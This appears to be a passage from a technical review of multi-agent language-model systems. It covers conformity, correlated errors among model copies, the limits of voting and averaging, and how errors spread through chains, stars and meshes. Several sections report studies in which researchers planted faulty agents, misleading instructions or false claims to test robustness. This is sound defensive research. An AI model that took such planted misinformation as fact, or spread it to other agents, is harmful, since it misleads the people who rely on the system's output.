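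Zhao and colleagues' strongest evidence that exchanging answers helps comes from applying the same final step, a vote followed by a judge, to the answers saved after each round. Accuracy was 76.5% before any exchange and 78.5% after three rounds. Because the method of choosing the final answer stayed the same, the exchange itself must have helped. However, many of their groups are made up of copies of a model with slightly altered weights, and those agents have more to learn from each other than four identical copies do.

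They also tested directly whether agents merely count. They took arguments for right and wrong answers, removed every mention of the answers, and matched the arguments in length. Arguments for the right answer moved both models further toward it than arguments for wrong answers did. This contradicts the symmetry in the urn model, at least for these models and questions.

The agents' answers became less varied even in debates that improved the vote. In one group based on Qwen3-4B, the vote's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 76.3% over five rounds, while the share of questions on which at least one agent was right fell from 84.0% to 76.3%. By the end, no agent had a correct answer that the vote missed, so a judge could not have found a better answer among them.

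These studies suggest that a short exchange helps when agents can recognise a good argument and the first vote often rejects a correct answer that some agent gave. An exchange can improve little on short arithmetic steps with an older 7-billion-parameter model, because a vote over its independent answers is already very accurate.

### How readily agents give in

Conformity means giving up one's own answer because others agree on a different one. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed twelve open-weight models seven identical wrong answers to questions from nine tasks. On average, the models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials when they had to answer immediately and in 6.7% when they first reasoned in writing.

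The revision round in the twelve-step mesh is the riskier kind because the agents must reply without writing out any reasoning. The rates themselves don't apply to this mesh, though, because each agent has only three peers, and they rarely all make the same mistake.

Batra and colleagues took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, cut them off before the first word of reasoning, and made the model choose an answer immediately. This choice matched the eventual answer in 49–65% of cases after a debate round, depending on the model, and in 13–35% after reflection. Much of the reasoning that followed a change of mind during debate may therefore have justified a decision the model had already made. Agents in a mesh also revise their answers just after reading those of other agents.

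Models differ widely in how easily they yield to their peers, and larger models evidently do not always yield less. In one experiment in *Silent Dissent* (2026), 8% of Qwen3.5-4B agents gave in, compared with 39% of agents using the much larger Qwen3.6-27B and 90% of those using a Llama model, although the question sets differed.

Conformity does more harm when majorities are often wrong, or when agents yield to wrong majorities more readily than to right ones. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that, compared with a mixed group of peers, a unanimously wrong group greatly increased changes from right to wrong, while a unanimously right group increased changes from wrong to right much less. Asking the model to reason first did not reliably prevent the harmful changes while keeping the useful ones. Making agents more stubborn would also make them hold on to their mistakes.

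### Repeated averaging and the speed of agreement

The standard mathematical account of how a group reaches agreement is older than language models. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described agents that repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of the opinions they see:

*xᵢ*(*t* + 1) = *wᵢ₁x₁*(*t*) + *wᵢ₂x₂*(*t*) + … + *wᵢₙxₙ*(*t*)

Here *xᵢ* is agent *i*'s opinion, and *wᵢⱼ* is the weight agent *i* gives to agent *j*'s opinion. The weights are never negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

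If four agents start with 68, 68, 68 and 71, and each averages all four answers equally, they all hold 68.75 after one round. If they sit in a ring and each averages only its own answer and its two neighbours', the gap between the highest and lowest answers falls from 3 to 1 after one round and to 1/3 after two. In a ring of ten agents, disagreement shrinks by only about 13% a round in the long run, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 17 rounds (figures calculated for this reference). The speed of convergence depends on the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the weight matrix, which records who reads whom and how much weight each answer gets.

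Agents agree at the same speed whether or not their opinions are correct. Four agents that start with 71, 71, 71 and 68 settle on 70.25 just as fast. Averaging also cannot produce a value outside the starting range, so a group whose answers start between 71 and 73 will never reach 68.

Language-model agents that read each other's answers can end up more confident in the correct answer than any of them was at the start, because they may redo the calculation or draw on what they learned in training. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, arranged three agents in a ring to diagnose diseases from lists of symptoms. With Llama-3.1-70B, the probability given to the correct disease often rose above every agent's starting figure. Pokharel and Dantu account for this by treating each agent as also pulled toward a hidden belief of its own. Including this pull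 clearly improved predictions of new runs for Llama but made them worse for gpt-oss-20b, whose agents behaved more like simple averagers.

DeGroot's model can also fail to predict what a group will agree on. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), agents reached consensus, but DeGroot's model correctly predicted whether they would end up for, neutral or against in 32% of cases, compared with 33% for random guessing.

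In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) attributes the final opinion mainly to the agents' own bias. In tests of eight small models, 22% to 68% of updates put an agent's confidence in a claim outside the range between its previous confidence and its peer's. Groups of twelve copies of Qwen2.5-7B ended with an average confidence of 73% in false claims, while groups of Llama-3.1-8B ended at 14%. Changing the graph moved a model's result by at most 11 percentage points.

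The title of Dhayalkar's paper is stronger than this evidence supports. In every graph, each agent read only one neighbour per round, whereas an agent in a mesh reads all the proposals together. The test therefore varied which agents could read each other, but not how many answers each one read at once.

### Agreement in the star and the mesh

Parks and Alharthi suggest that disagreement shrank faster in the star than in the mesh because the judge acts as a bottleneck. But in both arrangements, a single state replaces all the proposals after each step, so the agents all start the next step from the same input. They therefore create new disagreement at each step, whereas in DeGroot's model the disagreement at step 5 would be what remains of the disagreement at step 4.

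The measured rates are also a weak basis for ranking the star and the mesh. Over 100 trials, the mean logarithmic change per step was −3.44 in the star (standard deviation 2.40) and −1.66 in the mesh (standard deviation 42.25). The standard error of the mesh's mean is about 4.2, more than twice the difference between the two means (calculated for this reference).

The star's rate also seems too large, since it implies that disagreement shrank by a factor of about 10¹⁶ over the eleven intervals between steps. With Values written to two decimal places, the smallest possible non-zero disagreement among four agents is 0.005, so real gaps can't shrink nearly that much. The program probably replaced zero with a tiny number when all four agents matched exactly, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. If so, the rate depends heavily on that number and on how often the agents matched at the first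 and last steps.

The star's sharp early fall in disagreement may still be real, but the mesh could look slower because its agents agreed sooner. Parks and Alharthi's definition of disagreement does not specify which round of the mesh it uses. If they measured it after the agents revised their answers, those agents would already have been close to agreement at step 1, and their disagreement could not have fallen much further. The star's leaves, which cannot revise, would have started further apart.

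### Why their errors were so similar

The trials varied enough that the mesh's true mean cumulative error could be anywhere from about 210 below the star's to 320 above it (an approximate 95% interval calculated for this reference). The data therefore don't show that either arrangement was better.

One would expect the star and the mesh to produce close results, because the star's judge and the mesh's revising agents read the same material and work under the same restrictions. The mesh is thus nearly a star with four judges that vote. With identical prompts and restrictive sampling, the four will often write the same answer, and then the vote adds little to a single judge's answer.

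This explanation does not cover the test with the planted shift of 15, in which the star did far worse than the mesh, by a gap too large to be chance. A vote may protect the state from an occasional absurd answer by a single judge, but that should also have lowered the mesh's cumulative error.

The near tie may not hold for other designs either. Choi and colleagues also tested a centralised debate, in which one agent combined the others' responses and wrote the update each round. On arithmetic, with the same Qwen model, this design scored 43% after two rounds, compared with 76% when all the agents read each other's responses and 99% when they voted without exchanging responses.

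## Mistakes that all the agents share

The √*k* rule for averages and the success rates for votes both assume that agents err independently. This assumption is least plausible for copies of one model that read the same prompt. If all four agents write 71 instead of 68, the average is 71, the vote is unanimous, and a judge sees no disagreement.

### Why copies repeat a mistake

Sampling a model again gives another answer from the same distribution, which helps when the model usually gets the step right. But if training has left the model with a wrong fact or an unreliable way of multiplying, the next sample will probably contain the same error. Models from different companies can share such weaknesses because their training texts overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the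 same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

Ambiguous instructions, such as the third rule of the twelve-step task, can mislead all the agents at once, even if their arithmetic is perfect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes the same point about software. No matter how many models check a program, they all check it against the same specification, which may be faulty.

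Agents also share a mistake when they all read the same wrong number in the state, however well they apply the rules.

### The limit on averaging

Suppose each of *k* agents makes an error with mean zero and variance *σ*², and any two errors have correlation *ρ*. The variance of their sum is made up of *k* variances of *σ*² and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of *ρσ*². Dividing by *k*², as before, gives the variance of the average:

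*σ*²[1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]/*k*

This equals *ρσ*² + (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*k*. The first term is the part of the error that all the agents share, and it doesn't change with the number of agents. Parks and Alharthi reach the same formula by giving all the agents at a step one common error and each agent an additional error of its own.

The cumulative error therefore falls by a factor of √(*k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]) instead of √*k*. As the number of agents grows, the factor approaches 1/√*ρ*. The table, calculated for this reference, shows the reduction compared with one agent per step.

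| Correlation *ρ* | 4 agents | 10 agents | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.16 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 2.29 | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the formula, the common error is a new random draw at each step. A common bias in the same direction at every step is worse, because it does not cancel between steps. With a slope *L* of 1 and a bias a quarter the size of the random error, four agents reduce the typical error by a factor of 1.84 at the first step, 1.32 at step 12 and 1.06 at step 100 (again calculated for this reference).

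### The limit on voting

Majority voting has a similar limit. Suppose each agent is right 90% of the time, but at some steps all the agents make the same mistake, and at the others they err independently. The table gives the chance of completing twelve steps correctly with a majority vote at each one. The chance for one agent alone is 0.28 (all figures calculated for this reference).

| Share of an agent's mistakes that all agents make together | Correlation | 5 agents | Unlimited agents |
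|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| One fifth | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Half | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| All | 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

A vote can also do worse than a single agent when the model's most likely answer is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured how often this happens to small models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Althoubi (2026) reports in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Agreement was also a poor guide to correctness in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), which analyzed 265,000 samples. On GPQA-Diamond, 48% of the cases with high agreement among a model's own answers were wrong.

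How often a vote fails depends partly on how often *all* the agents fail together, which pairwise correlation doesn't fully determine. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on competition mathematics. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could exceed 94.8% accuracy. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail on 2.1% of problems. Because the 5.2% rests on only 17 problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

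### The correlation in the twelve-step experiment

Parks and Alharthi also use the formula to infer, from the star's ratio of 1.77, that the correlation between agents' errors is at most about 0.06. This appears to be a slip. Solving the formula for *ρ* gives (*k*/*R*² − 1)/(*k* − 1), where *R* is the ratio, which comes to 0.09 for the star and 0.13 for the mesh. A correlation of 0.06 would have produced a ratio of 1.84.

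Both correlations could also be higher, since the 95% intervals for the two ratios allow values up to 0.29 in the star and 0.35 in the mesh (all calculated for this reference).

More seriously, the formula describes averages, but neither the star nor the mesh averages its answers. The star's leaves and the mesh's first-round agents are copies of the same model with the same rules and settings, so their errors should be about equally correlated when they read the same state. If so, the gap between 0.09 and 0.13 comes from chance or from how each arrangement merges answers. A judge that adds its own mistakes makes the leaves' errors look more correlated than they are, while a vote that throws out an absurd Value makes errors look less correlated. Both may have happened, and we can't separate their effects using the ratio.

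If researchers saved the leaves' proposals, they could determine whether leaves make the same mistakes by counting the steps at which two leaves were both wrong and checking how often their wrong Values matched.

Votes that Choi and colleagues held among five copies of the same Qwen model give indirect evidence of how correlated the copies' errors are. If each answer had independently had the model's average chance of being right, a majority would have been right 95% of the time on arithmetic and 93% on professional medicine (calculated for this reference). The actual votes were right 99.0% and 79.4% of the time. In arithmetic, the wrong answers were apparently so scattered that the right one could win without a majority. In medicine, the copies mostly failed on the same questions. A low correlation is therefore plausible for arithmetic slips in the twelve-step task, but the votes provide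 no evidence about misreadings of the third rule.

### Measured correlation within and between models

Direct measurements range from almost no correlation to almost complete correlation, depending mainly on the task.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million rough numerical estimates from 15 open-weight models before any agent saw another's answer. Errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.91 between answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and had no bias on each question, averaging would have reduced it by 74–79%.

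The model's answers to any given question nonetheless varied independently around its own average, so knowing that one answer was above that average barely helped predict the next. That average was wrong, and neither the mean nor the median can correct it, because adding the same amount to every answer shifts the result by that amount.

Meyerson and colleagues found the opposite in the Towers of Hanoi. They ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 sampled steps, and it was never wrong on the same step in both runs. With an error rate of about one in a thousand, each run would contain only about ten errors, so the result doesn't rule out a repeat rate of up to about 25% (calculated for this reference). Even that rate would be far from the near-identical errors in the estimation task. The agents had a complete strategy and all the facts, and their remaining errors were mostly occasional lapses.

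Different models share fewer errors than copies of one model do, but they still share many. In one dataset from Kim, Garg and colleagues, covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In another, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more if they came from the same company or were individually more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on that test, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

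*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses the correlation between judges' errors to calculate how many independent votes the judges are worth. For *k* judges whose errors have a mean correlation of *ρ*, the number is *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The reference answer was the majority opinion of 100 people, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of an unclear sentence.

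Reasoning before answering makes the remaining errors more alike. Althoubi switched hidden reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models and drew eight answers to each problem. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on a mathematics test, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. But reasoning also cut by a factor of 2.7 the share of problems on which most answers were wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled, and voting corrected about a quarter of the errors on that mathematics test with or without reasoning.

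### Mixing different models

Mixing models makes their errors less correlated, but a weaker model also adds more errors of its own. Chen compared three answers from the best single model with one answer each from three models of similar quality. The errors had a correlation of 0.80 for the single model and 0.42 for the mixed group, and the mixed group was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate. When the three models differed in quality, their vote on a hard test was on average 10 points less accurate than the best member, because the two weaker models could outvote it.

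Fortuna and Bertalanič found much the same on numerical tasks. A team that mixed five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of each model had on average, but it did no better than the team of copies of the best one. None of the 4,928 mixtures they scored significantly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model.

A formula from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, helps explain why diversity buys so little. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

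*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each err 20% of the time, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces shared errors to 6.8% (calculated for this reference). Gorbett and colleagues measured the same fall in correlation when they paired models from different families and read their verdicts from internal activations, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the activations, shared errors rose slightly.

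Choosing models by their measured behaviour may reduce shared mistakes more than choosing them by company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared how 38 models wrote their answers to unrelated prompts, measuring similarity by how well the texts compressed together. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for dissimilarity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

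The gains can be larger in software, where independent programs often fail on different inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which a vote among three agent-written versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment it cites, mixing models achieved less than half the gain expected if their failures were independent. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026), pairs that combined a human-written program with a model-written one were less likely to fail together than pairs from either source alone. On one problem, the mixed pairs were about twice as reliable as pairs of model-written programs. In these comparisons, a pair counts as failing only if both programs fail, which assumes there is a way to tell which output is right.

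In a star, replacing the judge with a different model may help more than replacing any other agent. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because they accepted mistakes they would have made themselves. In the twelve-step test, the judge was the same model as the leaf agents.

### Rewording, discarding and checking

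Rewording the prompt can help if one particular phrasing causes the mistake. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) combined reworded questions with a vote that gives more weight to answers that stay the same across very different wordings. This beat plain majority voting by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points on five tests. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each of five agents a different template for breaking down the problem, which lowered the error by 4.6%, but the result wasn't significant once they allowed for the number of statistical tests. Raising the sampling temperature changed the agent team's error by about 1% at most, even though it made one model's answers spread more than four times as widely around the same wrong numbers.

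Rewording can also change a task that has exact rules. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of robot instructions, one author judged that 78 of 240 paraphrases changed the task, though a language model had approved all of them as equivalent. For the twelve-step task, it would be safer to fix the third rule's wording once than to give each agent a different version. Different versions might at least split the agents between the two readings, so that they visibly disagree instead of all making the same error.

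Discarding suspect answers works when a shared error comes with visible signs, such as the over-long and badly formatted replies in MAKER. A model's confidence is a much weaker sign. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, in 280 combinations of method, model and test, and none was significantly better than a plain vote.

An outside check is the only one of these remedies that doesn't depend on some agent being right. *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when a panel of judges is likely to share an error and has those verdicts checked against source material. Gorbett and colleagues instead ask a model about a claim and its opposite, since a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In their worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The check could prove that at least 11% were false without reference answers, but it misses errors when a model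 consistently accepts a false claim and rejects its opposite.

In the twelve-step task, a simple program could reject any Value outside the range from 34.5 to 115.5, if the run starts inside that range. This would stop a misplaced decimal point even if all four leaves repeated it, but it would let 71 through. A check must also cover the step where errors occur. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had models list the factors of an estimate and left the multiplication to a program, the share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. The errors came from the models' poorly chosen factors, which the program multiplied with nothing to restrain the result.

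### Errors already in the state

Even independent agents can't outvote an error they all inherit. In the example from the first section, step 1 produced 71, B, 4 instead of 68, A, 4. At step 2, four leaves that apply the rules correctly would all write 45.25 and so vote unanimously for it, although the correct Value is 93. Yu and colleagues found that accuracy fell more when every agent received the same false input than when only one did.

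In the growth law, merging reduces only the new errors made at each step. If the slope is 1 and the errors are independent, eleven twelfths of the mean squared error at step 12 comes from earlier steps, whether one agent or four worked on each step.

Redundancy therefore helps most in the early steps. In the same model, a twelve-step chain has a cumulative error of about 29*σ*. Using four agents for each of the first six steps and one for each of the rest lowers this to about 19*σ*. Reversing the order takes the same number of calls but lowers the error only to about 27*σ*, because the early errors are already in the state by the time the extra agents are used (calculated for this reference).

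An agent needs more than the current state to repair an inherited error. If the system also passes on the previous state (48, A, 4), an agent can redo step 1, get 68 and notice the conflict with 71. Pushkin and Abbé's method makes partial use of this by starting some agents one move earlier. But if the 48 was wrong, redoing the step won't reveal that error, and the agents would need an even older state to find it.

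## When extra links spread one agent's error further

An agent that reads more answers has more chances to notice its own mistake, but also more chances to copy someone else's. In the twelve-step experiment, the chain had the largest cumulative error. Several other studies found that a chain limits the spread of one agent's error better than a dense network does, but those studies used planted errors. The cumulative error in the twelve-step task came from new mistakes the agents made as they worked.

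### One wrong agent among six

Shen and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions from MMLU to six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles. They began with a fully connected network and removed links at random until only a chain remained. For each network they took 500 questions that the group had answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer, and checked whether the group's final answer also became wrong.

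They repeated this for each agent and combined the results into one score:

score = (*c*₁/√*d*₁ + *c*₂/√*d*₂ + … + *c*₆/√*d*₆) / 6

Here *cᵢ* is 1 if agent *i*'s planted answer changed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and *dᵢ* is the number of links that agent has. The chain's score was up to 19% lower than the full network's.

Dividing by √*dᵢ* stops well-connected agents from dominating the score, but it also hides much of the difference between the networks. In the full network every agent has five links, so each changed outcome counts as 0.45. In the chain, a change counts as 1 if one of the two end agents caused it and 0.71 if one of the four middle agents did. If the 19% is a relative difference, planted errors changed the chain's answer 36–51% as often as the full network's, depending on which agents in the chain caused the changes (calculated for this reference).

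The same links also spread correct answers. When Shen and colleagues gave one agent the correct answer to questions the group had got wrong, the full network scored 10.5% higher than the chain. Without the weighting, the correct answer prevailed 1.7 to 2.5 times as often in the full network (again calculated for this reference). Accuracy was highest at a moderate number of links, which the researchers attribute to a balance between spreading errors and spreading correct answers.

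They also compared fixed arrangements of GPT-4o agents without planting anything. Random networks have an intermediate number of links.

| Arrangement | MMLU | GSM8K (school word problems) | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 83.0% | 88.3% | 84.5% |
| Random network | 84.3% | 86.9% | 85.3% |
| Fully connected network | 82.4% | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| Debate | 85.0% | 91.4% | 87.5% |

The chain beat the fully connected network even though all the errors were fresh. But every agent in this chain also received the original question, so the chain was closer to a series of second attempts than to a long calculation. The number of links can't explain all the results in the table, because debate did best and its agents normally read everyone's answers too. Speaking order may matter more, since debaters first answer independently, whereas later agents in this fully connected network read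 other answers before giving their own.

The paper also reports a contrary result. When the researchers gave one GPT-4o agent a misleading instruction, simple arrangements such as chains and trees lost up to 11.8% of their accuracy, while a network that their own design method had fitted to the question lost 1.24%.

### An agent that repeats its error for ten rounds

In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also used six agents, but one kept arguing for a wrong answer over ten rounds. The table gives the accuracy of the other five, all running GPT-4o-mini, in the first and last rounds.

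| Arrangement | Facts | Common sense | Multi-step maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5% → 84.2% | 64.9% → 65.4% | 86.6% → 83.7% |
| Star | 95.0% → 66.8% | 64.1% → 53.5% | 86.7% → 84.8% |
| Complete network | 94.1% → 80.4% | 63.6% → 58.3% | 87.1% → 85.8% |

On facts and common sense, the chain held up best and the star worst. The complete network, which has the most links, lost less accuracy on facts than the star, a tree or a ring. These results fit poorly with Yu, Wang and colleagues' own conclusion that highly connected systems are more vulnerable. The chain's advantage may come partly from how accuracy is averaged. If messages in the chain travel only one way, agents before the faulty one never read its answer, but their accuracy still counts in the average.

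In mathematics, the complete network ended slightly ahead of the others. Its accuracy rose from 87.1% to 89.6% in the third round and then fell, while the chain's never rose above its starting level. The agents may have corrected one another's fresh errors at first, before the faulty agent gradually persuaded some of them. But the rise amounts to only about three of the 113 questions, so it could be chance.

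Adding normal agents did not dilute the error. In one test with a growing star, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 71.1%.

### One false claim in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues followed one claim, an outdated notice that a data source had moved, through groups of three or four agents built with six software frameworks. The agents had different jobs, such as designing, coding and reviewing. The claim started with the first agent in the workflow, and the researchers counted how many came to rely on it.

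In the chains, the claim spread one role at a time. In the stars, it reached the workers once the hub accepted it. In the two frameworks where everyone reads a shared conversation, all the agents adopted it within three steps, though these groups had three agents and the others had four. Adoption reached 100% in five of the six frameworks and 89% in the sixth, a chain built with LangChain. Including a reviewer did not reliably stop the claim, perhaps because a reviewer that reads only the other agents' work has no independent record of where the data is.

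A separate test used five agents and a meaningless codeword, and counted an agent as soon as it repeated the codeword exactly. After five rounds, the codeword had reached 100% of agents in a star, 98% in a group where everyone reads everyone, and 92% in a chain. It spread more slowly in the decentralized group than in the star, but the final difference was small. These figures show how far a piece of text can travel when nobody has a reason to reject it. They say little about how well agents catch mistakes. (Xie and colleagues also used the curves to fit a formula for when a claim takes hold.)

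The claim's starting point affected its spread far more than the final percentages show. In the two star frameworks, a claim that started at the hub reached every agent, but one that started with a worker reached only 16% in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph. One worker in a group of four is already 25% of the agents, so if these figures are average shares of agents, the worker often neither passed on the claim nor used it, possibly because the supervisor never called on that worker.

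Even two stars can differ greatly in how often a false claim reaches the final result. In later runs with false claims in ordinary messages, this happened 42% of the time in CrewAI and almost always in LangGraph.

### Judges that compare versions

Three further studies also found that chains suffer most, as in the twelve-step experiment, but for different reasons. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested six existing systems on programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts. One agent in each system was made faulty, either by changing its role description or by inserting mistakes into its messages. Average performance fell by 23.7% in linear systems, 10.5% in flat ones and 5.5% in hierarchical ones.

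The authors attribute the last result to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the same work. In one hierarchical system, for example, two agents debate and a judge decides, so if one debater is faulty, the judge still has the other's answer. In the linear systems, the faulty agent was the programmer, and no other agent wrote a competing program. The comparison is therefore mostly between systems that duplicate work and systems that divide it. It also provides little evidence about dense networks, because one of the two "flat" systems has only two agents, which take turns.

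The ranking was the same for both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and for both ways of introducing errors, but the exact figures are less certain. The paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical systems instead of 5.5%. The mix of tasks may also have favoured these systems, because faulty agents reduced performance most on programming, and one linear and one flat system were tested only on programming.

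A chain can also be made less vulnerable to errors without changing the links between its original agents. In a chain of analyst, coder and tester, a faulty coder reduced the success rate on programming problems from 76.2% to 43.3%. The rate recovered to 75.0% when Huang and colleagues told every agent that it could challenge what it received and added an inspector that corrected all messages.

Planted errors occasionally improved the result. When a mistake was obvious, other agents demanded a correction, and the repair sometimes removed an older error as well. Testing a group with obvious errors can therefore overstate how well it catches subtle ones.

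### A bypass around a damaged message

Faults can also occur while a correct result is being sent to the next agent. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair. They delayed, shortened, altered or removed messages, or replaced them with outdated ones. Under these faults, agents in a "flat" arrangement completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% in a sequential arrangement and 3.2% in a hierarchical one.

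The flat arrangement adds one link to the sequential chain of planner, worker, verifier and decision maker. This link sends a copy of the worker's evidence directly to the decision maker. The agents still have different roles, so the arrangement is not a mesh of agents doing the same work. When the worker's message to the verifier disappeared, the undamaged copy raised the success rate by 66.5 percentage points. When the fault occurred before the two paths separated, the gain was less than 0.7 points.

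The 53% depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose, because five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment hit the handoff that the additional link bypasses. The success test was also strict, since some tasks required the correct evidence as well as the correct answer. One run with the right final answer counted as a failure because three evidence fields were missing, so the figure of about 3% does not mean that the other arrangements gave wrong answers 97% of the time.

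The same explanation accounts for the poor result for hierarchy, which appears to contradict Huang and colleagues. The supervisor in this study receives evidence from only one worker, so it can't compare that evidence with a second version.

Some chains recovered without an extra link because the agents could look up the data again. In 110 sequential and hierarchical runs on administration tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash, an earlier message containing an observation was lost. The agents later received a table of data in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed.

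In a matched comparison, switching to a different model rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to the flat arrangement rescued 19–27%. A more capable model cannot recover information it never received. Zhou and colleagues point out that sending a second copy of altered evidence does not help either, because the copy contains the same error.

### One planted opinion

Chataigner and colleagues used five agents that all saw the full case. They replaced one agent's answer with a stereotyped judgement only once, and the agent behaved normally afterwards. Dense networks changed their decisions least and sequential networks changed them most.

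With Qwen3-8B, replacing the first agent's answer in a chain changed about 25% of the second agent's decisions. In the fully connected network, later decisions rarely changed until the researchers replaced the answers of four of the five agents at once. Even then, only about 12% changed.

An agent in the fully connected network reads four answers and has already given one of its own, so a single planted opinion has little influence. An agent in the chain reads only the planted opinion and has no earlier answer of its own to compare it with. The fully connected network also makes its final decision by vote, while the chain uses the last agent's answer.

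In the star, how far an error spread again depended on where it entered. Replacing the central agent's first answer changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions and 22% of the central agent's own later decisions. Replacing the answers of one to three outer agents had almost no effect.

In the chain, a planted opinion generally had more effect when it entered late. With Gemma-4-26B-A4B, replacing the first agent's answer changed an average of 17% of decisions, while replacing the fourth agent's changed 30%. Huang and colleagues found that early errors can be worse. A faulty product manager reduced a software team's score to 22.0%, compared with 26.8% for a faulty engineer. The type of work may explain the difference. Later agents can overturn an early opinion if they have the facts of the case, but an engineer who receives a faulty specification may build exactly what it says.

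Gemma-4-26B-A4B tended to move away from the planted judgement in chains, and some models changed many decisions between runs even without a planted answer.

### What separates the studies

The table sets out the main differences, including those in the twelve-step experiment.

| Study | Error and where it enters | Do agents duplicate work? | Can they see the original problem? | Who decides? | Worst result |
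|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parks and Alharthi | Fresh, in any agent; stays in the state | Only in star and mesh | No, only the current state | Judge, vote or one agent per step | Chain |
| Shen and colleagues | Planted in each agent in turn; persists | Yes | Yes | The group | Full network |
| Yu, Wang and colleagues | Planted in one agent; repeated every round | Yes | Yes | Nobody; all normal agents count | Star, except in maths |
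| Xie and colleagues | Planted at the entrance; stays in the conversation | No | Yes, but with little evidence about the claim | Nobody; adopters count | Nearly all groups alike |
| Huang and colleagues | Planted in one worker; usually repeated | Mainly in hierarchies | Varies | Tester, partner or judge | Linear |
| Zhou and colleagues | One damaged message | No | Sometimes, by looking again | Decision maker or supervisor | Sequential and hierarchical |
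| Chataigner and colleagues | One planted answer, at various positions | Yes | Yes | Vote, centre or last agent | Chain and ring |

These distinctions resolve many of the apparent contradictions. A hierarchy did well when its judge could compare rival answers and badly when its supervisor depended on one worker. A star resisted a faulty outer agent but not a faulty centre. The star also did poorly on the twelve-step task with a planted shift, but that result fits neither case because every agent read the same altered input.

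The results of Shen and colleagues and Chataigner and colleagues are harder to reconcile. Both planted errors in groups whose agents duplicated one another's work and could see the original question, but Shen and colleagues found the fully connected network most vulnerable, while Chataigner and colleagues found that the chain was.

### How persistence can reverse the ranking

A simple probability model illustrates how the spread of an error could depend heavily on whether the faulty agent keeps repeating it. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question and only one is wrong. An agent that reads the wrong answer copies it with a fixed probability.

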